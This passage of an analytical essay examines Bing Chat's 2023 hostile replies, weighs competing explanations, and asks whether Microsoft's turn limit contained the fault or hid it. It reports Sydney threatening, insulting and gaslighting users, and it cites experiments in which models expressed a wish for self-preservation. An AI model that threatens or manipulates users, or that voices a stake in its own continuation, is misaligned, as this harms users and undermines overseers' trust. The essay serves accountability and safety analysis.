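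The maker could lift the limit on a chatbot that becomes repetitive 200 times a day, because that would be a minor nuisance. But even 20 failures a day would be too many if the chatbot encouraged suicide, and the maker would need a larger test or a better repair before lifting the limit.

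## What a limit is evidence of: competing readings of Bing Chat

Microsoft's announcements about the turn limit included no test of Bing Chat without it, so outsiders had to judge the model from the replies users posted and from Microsoft's own account. They came to different conclusions. The cap dealt with most of the problem if long sessions merely confused the model, but it hid part of the problem if the model itself was badly trained.

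### Three explanations

Microsoft said that very long sessions confused a system that otherwise worked. This explanation has more merit than critics usually allow. In its April 2023 account of its safety work, Microsoft describes numerous rounds of tests before launch in which experts tried to make the chatbot misbehave, while other testers looked for faults without attacking it. If hostile replies had been common, the testers should have seen them.

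The conversations that did go wrong were often about the chatbot itself. OnMSFT's *Major quality improvement coming to the new Bing this week* (2023) quotes Parakhin explaining that Microsoft had given the chatbot no backstory, so when users asked about its nature, it made things up and was easy to lead with earlier text. The writer Dan Sinker, whom Willison quoted at the time, went further. He argued that a chatbot that can draw only on the recent conversation reflects the user's tone and ideas, so anyone who talks to it for hours is ultimately talking to themselves.

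Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, blamed the model's training. In *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023), he collected examples of hostile replies and expressed surprise at how bad the fine-tuning seemed to be. "Misaligned" here means the model did not behave as Microsoft and OpenAI presumably wanted. ChatGPT also made things up, but it was very hard to get it to threaten anyone.

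Hubinger also raised a "scary hypothesis" that such failures are harder to remove from larger models. The evidence was thin. In the experiments Hubinger cited, the largest models expressed a wish for self-preservation about 60% of the time before any reinforcement learning, compared with about 50% for smaller ones.

One commenter objected that a model can produce a threat without planning anything, and that most of the replies did no real harm. Another answered that nobody had a reliable way to tell whether a threat involved planning. A company can decide whether to restrict a chatbot without settling that dispute, because a search engine that threatens its users is faulty either way.

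Gwern Branwen, commenting on the same post, suggested why the training might have been so poor. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's replies and further training rewards the kinds of replies they prefer. Branwen suspected that Microsoft had received an early version of GPT-4 without RLHF, had no time to add it before launch, and trained the model to imitate sample dialogues instead.

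Branwen had not used Bing Chat and relied on screenshots and public statements. One clue was Bing Chat's repetitive phrasing, which is typical of models without RLHF. Another was a talk in which Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible AI engineering team, described filters and training on labelled examples but did not mention RLHF. Microsoft later confirmed that Bing ran on an early version of GPT-4, so part of Branwen's guess was right.

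This theory also explains why conversation length would matter. A model trained only to imitate good conversations has few examples of how to recover from a bad one. After one strange reply, the context no longer resembles its training dialogues, which makes another strange reply more likely. Branwen thought ChatGPT could return to normal after such a reply but Sydney could not, and called shortening the conversation "a crude hack" for avoiding the problem.

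### What each explanation predicts

None of the three explanations came with a list of predictions, but each implies some.

| Explanation | Short sessions | Effect of tagging who said what | Later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: confusion in long sessions | Almost always fine | Large improvement in long sessions | Fine if the software keeps the context clear |
| Hubinger: a badly misaligned model | Hostile after mild provocation | Little effect on hostility | Bad unless the training improves, and perhaps harder to fix as models grow |
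| Branwen: no RLHF | Fine for ordinary requests, erratic for unusual ones | Some improvement, but poor recovery remains | Fine after RLHF, though able to imitate Sydney |

Bing's misbehavior in short sessions counts against Microsoft's explanation. Marvin von Hagen asked only what Bing knew and thought of him, and its first reply accused him of being a threat. Mirroring the user's tone can't explain that reply, but Hubinger's and Branwen's explanations both can, especially since Branwen expected search results to make the behavior worse. As people posted Bing's strangest replies, searches about Sydney would bring those replies into the context and give the model an example to follow.

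The higher caps that followed tagging may fit Branwen's explanation as well as Microsoft's. Microsoft raised the cap to 8 turns soon after it introduced tagging and to 15 within three weeks. But on 1 March, five days after announcing the tags, Parakhin described an update that used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Branwen took this to mean that Microsoft might not have used RLHF before. If so, Microsoft changed the model's weights as well as the layout of the context before it allowed longer sessions.

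Later models count against the scary hypothesis. The finished GPT-4, which OpenAI trained with RLHF and released in March 2023, did not become known for threatening people, and far more capable chatbots since then have mostly been polite. This leaves Hubinger's more modest claim that the fine-tuning was bad, which Branwen's theory explains. The threatening Copilot replies of 2024 show that hostility could still appear in a Microsoft product a year later, but they don't show what caused it.

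The most likely explanation combines all of this. Microsoft probably released a model with too little training in how to recover from a strange context, in software that mixed up the speakers and sometimes supplied the model with news about itself. The decision to cap sessions barely helps to choose between the explanations, because a company that believed any of them would have had good reason to impose a cap.

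### What Microsoft could have known before launch

Later in 2023 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft before the launch about the risks of releasing a chatbot built on an unfinished GPT-4 without further training. OpenAI reportedly said that reducing inaccurate or bizarre replies would take time. Microsoft told TheWrap that it did not comment on rumours or speculation (*Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*).

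Branwen treated the Journal's report as further proof that Microsoft had skipped RLHF, which goes too far because "more training" could mean several things. The Journal also described rivalry between the two companies, and anyone on OpenAI's side had a reason to blame Microsoft. But if the report is accurate, bizarre replies were a known risk of using the model at that stage, in conversations of any length.

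Parakhin presented the problem as a surprise. In posts that Branwen collected, he wrote that Sydney had run for a year in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". The team had concentrated on accuracy, security and the usual responsible-AI issues.

The support thread of 23 November 2022 contradicts this. According to *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023), Deepa Gupta, a user in India, reported that Sydney became rude after a comparison with a robot called Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen. The forum has since gone offline, but an archived copy of the thread survives (Willison, 2023, *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*).

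Fortune could not confirm that the quoted replies were genuine, but they were probably not invented, because they date from nearly three months before Sydney's style became famous. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* links the complaints to long conversations. In Gupta's own account, however, the rudeness began with a subject that seemed to trigger it, and a length cap would not have removed that trigger.

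Parakhin may not have seen the thread. Ben Schmidt, the data specialist who found it, noted that the Microsoft representative who answered Gupta had no idea what was going on. But in the 2026 podcast interview, Parakhin recalled that users in India had complained about gaslighting, so the claim of zero complaints is hard to accept.

It is not clear which model Gupta was using. A Microsoft spokesperson told The Verge that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature based on earlier models, and Parakhin described gradual changes from a Microsoft and Nvidia model to OpenAI's best model. If Gupta was using the older model, then GPT-4 was not the only model to become hostile, and Microsoft's own dialogue data or instructions are more likely causes. If it was the newer one, Microsoft had a public report of the hostility about eleven weeks before launch.

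Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Kevin Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but Microsoft had already run a trial outside the lab, which produced at least one clear report of them.

### Does a limit give false assurance?

Suppose a chatbot goes wrong only after turn 15, this happens in 100 sessions a day, and one in 50 of the affected users posts a screenshot. The public would see two bad replies a day. A five-turn cap would reduce that to zero, and so would fixing the model completely. Anyone who judged the chatbot by its screenshots would think the model was equally safe in both cases.

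The false-assurance argument against limits is that they hide failures without changing the model's weights. Visible failures push a company to spend money on a deeper repair, and they warn customers, regulators and other companies that use the same model. With a limit in place, that pressure falls, but the fault remains and can reappear when the company lifts the limit or uses the model in a product without one.

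Limits also make a fault harder for outsiders to study. Branwen wrote that Microsoft was already locking Bing Chat down by the time it had become interesting, and that the turn limit alone made some experiments difficult. Branwen later argued in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that none of Microsoft's patches had fixed anything fundamental. That claim is too confident if Microsoft did begin using RLHF in March 2023, but Microsoft published too little to refute it.

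Microsoft's defenders reasonably reply that a company trying to hide a fault would not announce it. Microsoft announced the cap on the day it took effect, citing long, confusing sessions. It was also already working on a repair. OnMSFT reported that on 18 February, one day after the cap, Parakhin promised a tagging system within the week. Microsoft then raised the cap as it changed the system.

The cap may even have added to the pressure. Users ran into it every day, and when Parakhin polled them about the number of turns, more than 90% wanted more. A cap that stops a conversation after five turns is harder to overlook than a filter, and it reminds everyone that something is wrong.

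The reply refutes the charge that Microsoft hid the cap or the existence of a problem, but it is weaker against the charge that Microsoft gave false assurance. A company can give users the longer chats they want without fixing anything, and Microsoft first raised the cap before the tags were ready. Its stated reason covered only the part of the problem that a cap could address. Its February posts did not discuss Gupta's thread or how much training the model had received, so a reader would have concluded that short sessions were safe.

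The stated reason also became outdated once the limit served mainly to slow down bots. Outsiders could have been wrong to take the limit as evidence of a continuing fault, or its later removal as evidence of a repair.

### When an incident counts as a warning

People who worry about AI often expect a "warning shot", a failure that does little damage but persuades everyone to take the danger seriously. Branwen argues that this expectation is circular. Calling an incident a warning shot is an interpretation, and people reach it only if they already accept that the risk is real. Everyone else sees the same incident as a minor bug that engineers quickly patched.

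A warning shot, by definition, does no terrible harm, so it tends to look clumsy or even funny. Sydney threatened people it could not hurt, and users turned its threats into memes and songs. Each patch then made the next odd reply seem more normal. Branwen compares this to industrial accidents, where investigators regularly find earlier faults that staff had learned to ignore because nothing bad had followed.

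People's earlier beliefs largely decide whether an incident leads to action, but an incident can still persuade those who were undecided. Suppose an incident is five times as likely if a model has a serious flaw as if it has a trivial one. Someone who thought a serious flaw had a 10% chance should now put it at 36%, and someone who started at 1% should end at about 5%. Both now think a serious flaw is more likely than they did before, but perhaps only the first will support an expensive repair.

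Some harmless or nearly harmless incidents have changed policy. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody but still caused a strong public backlash. Branwen replies that more serious nuclear accidents caused much less backlash, so nobody could have predicted which ones would provoke a strong reaction. That is a good reason not to rely on future incidents to change people's minds, and for a company to write down, before anything goes wrong, what rate or kind of failure would make it retrain or withdraw a model. The decision then depends less on how alarming or amusing the failure looks at the time.

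### What a developer should publish with a limit

A limit contains a fault if the developer knows what remains in the model and is working on it. It conceals the fault if outsiders can see only the product's improved behaviour. To let them tell the difference, a developer would have to publish the following:

1. The earliest known report of the fault, including reports from trials in other countries and warnings from the company that supplied the model.
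2. The rate of bad replies at each turn before the limit, with the number of sessions behind each figure and a definition of a bad reply.
3. The rate when the current model continues the recorded failures *without* the limit, updated each time the developer changes the limit or the model.
4. A dated list of changes that keeps new weights separate from new prompts, filters and software.
5. Any other products that use the same model without the limit.
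6. The result that would justify lifting the limit, and a notice if the limit stays in place for a different reason.

The third item matters most because it shows outsiders what behavior the limit is preventing. They can also see which repair worked if the rate falls after a change to the weights but not after a change to the prompt.

Microsoft could have produced much of this in 2023. The company recalculated a metric for how well Bing avoided harmful content whenever the product changed, but the measurement section of its April account gives no values.

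Publishing prompts that reliably cause failures would help people who want to cause them, but the developer can release failure rates and general descriptions while keeping the prompts private. A company facing lawsuits will also be reluctant to publish its own failure rates. It could instead let an independent tester use the model without the limit and publish the results. This would also be more convincing, since a company that chooses its own test conversations can make almost any model look repaired.
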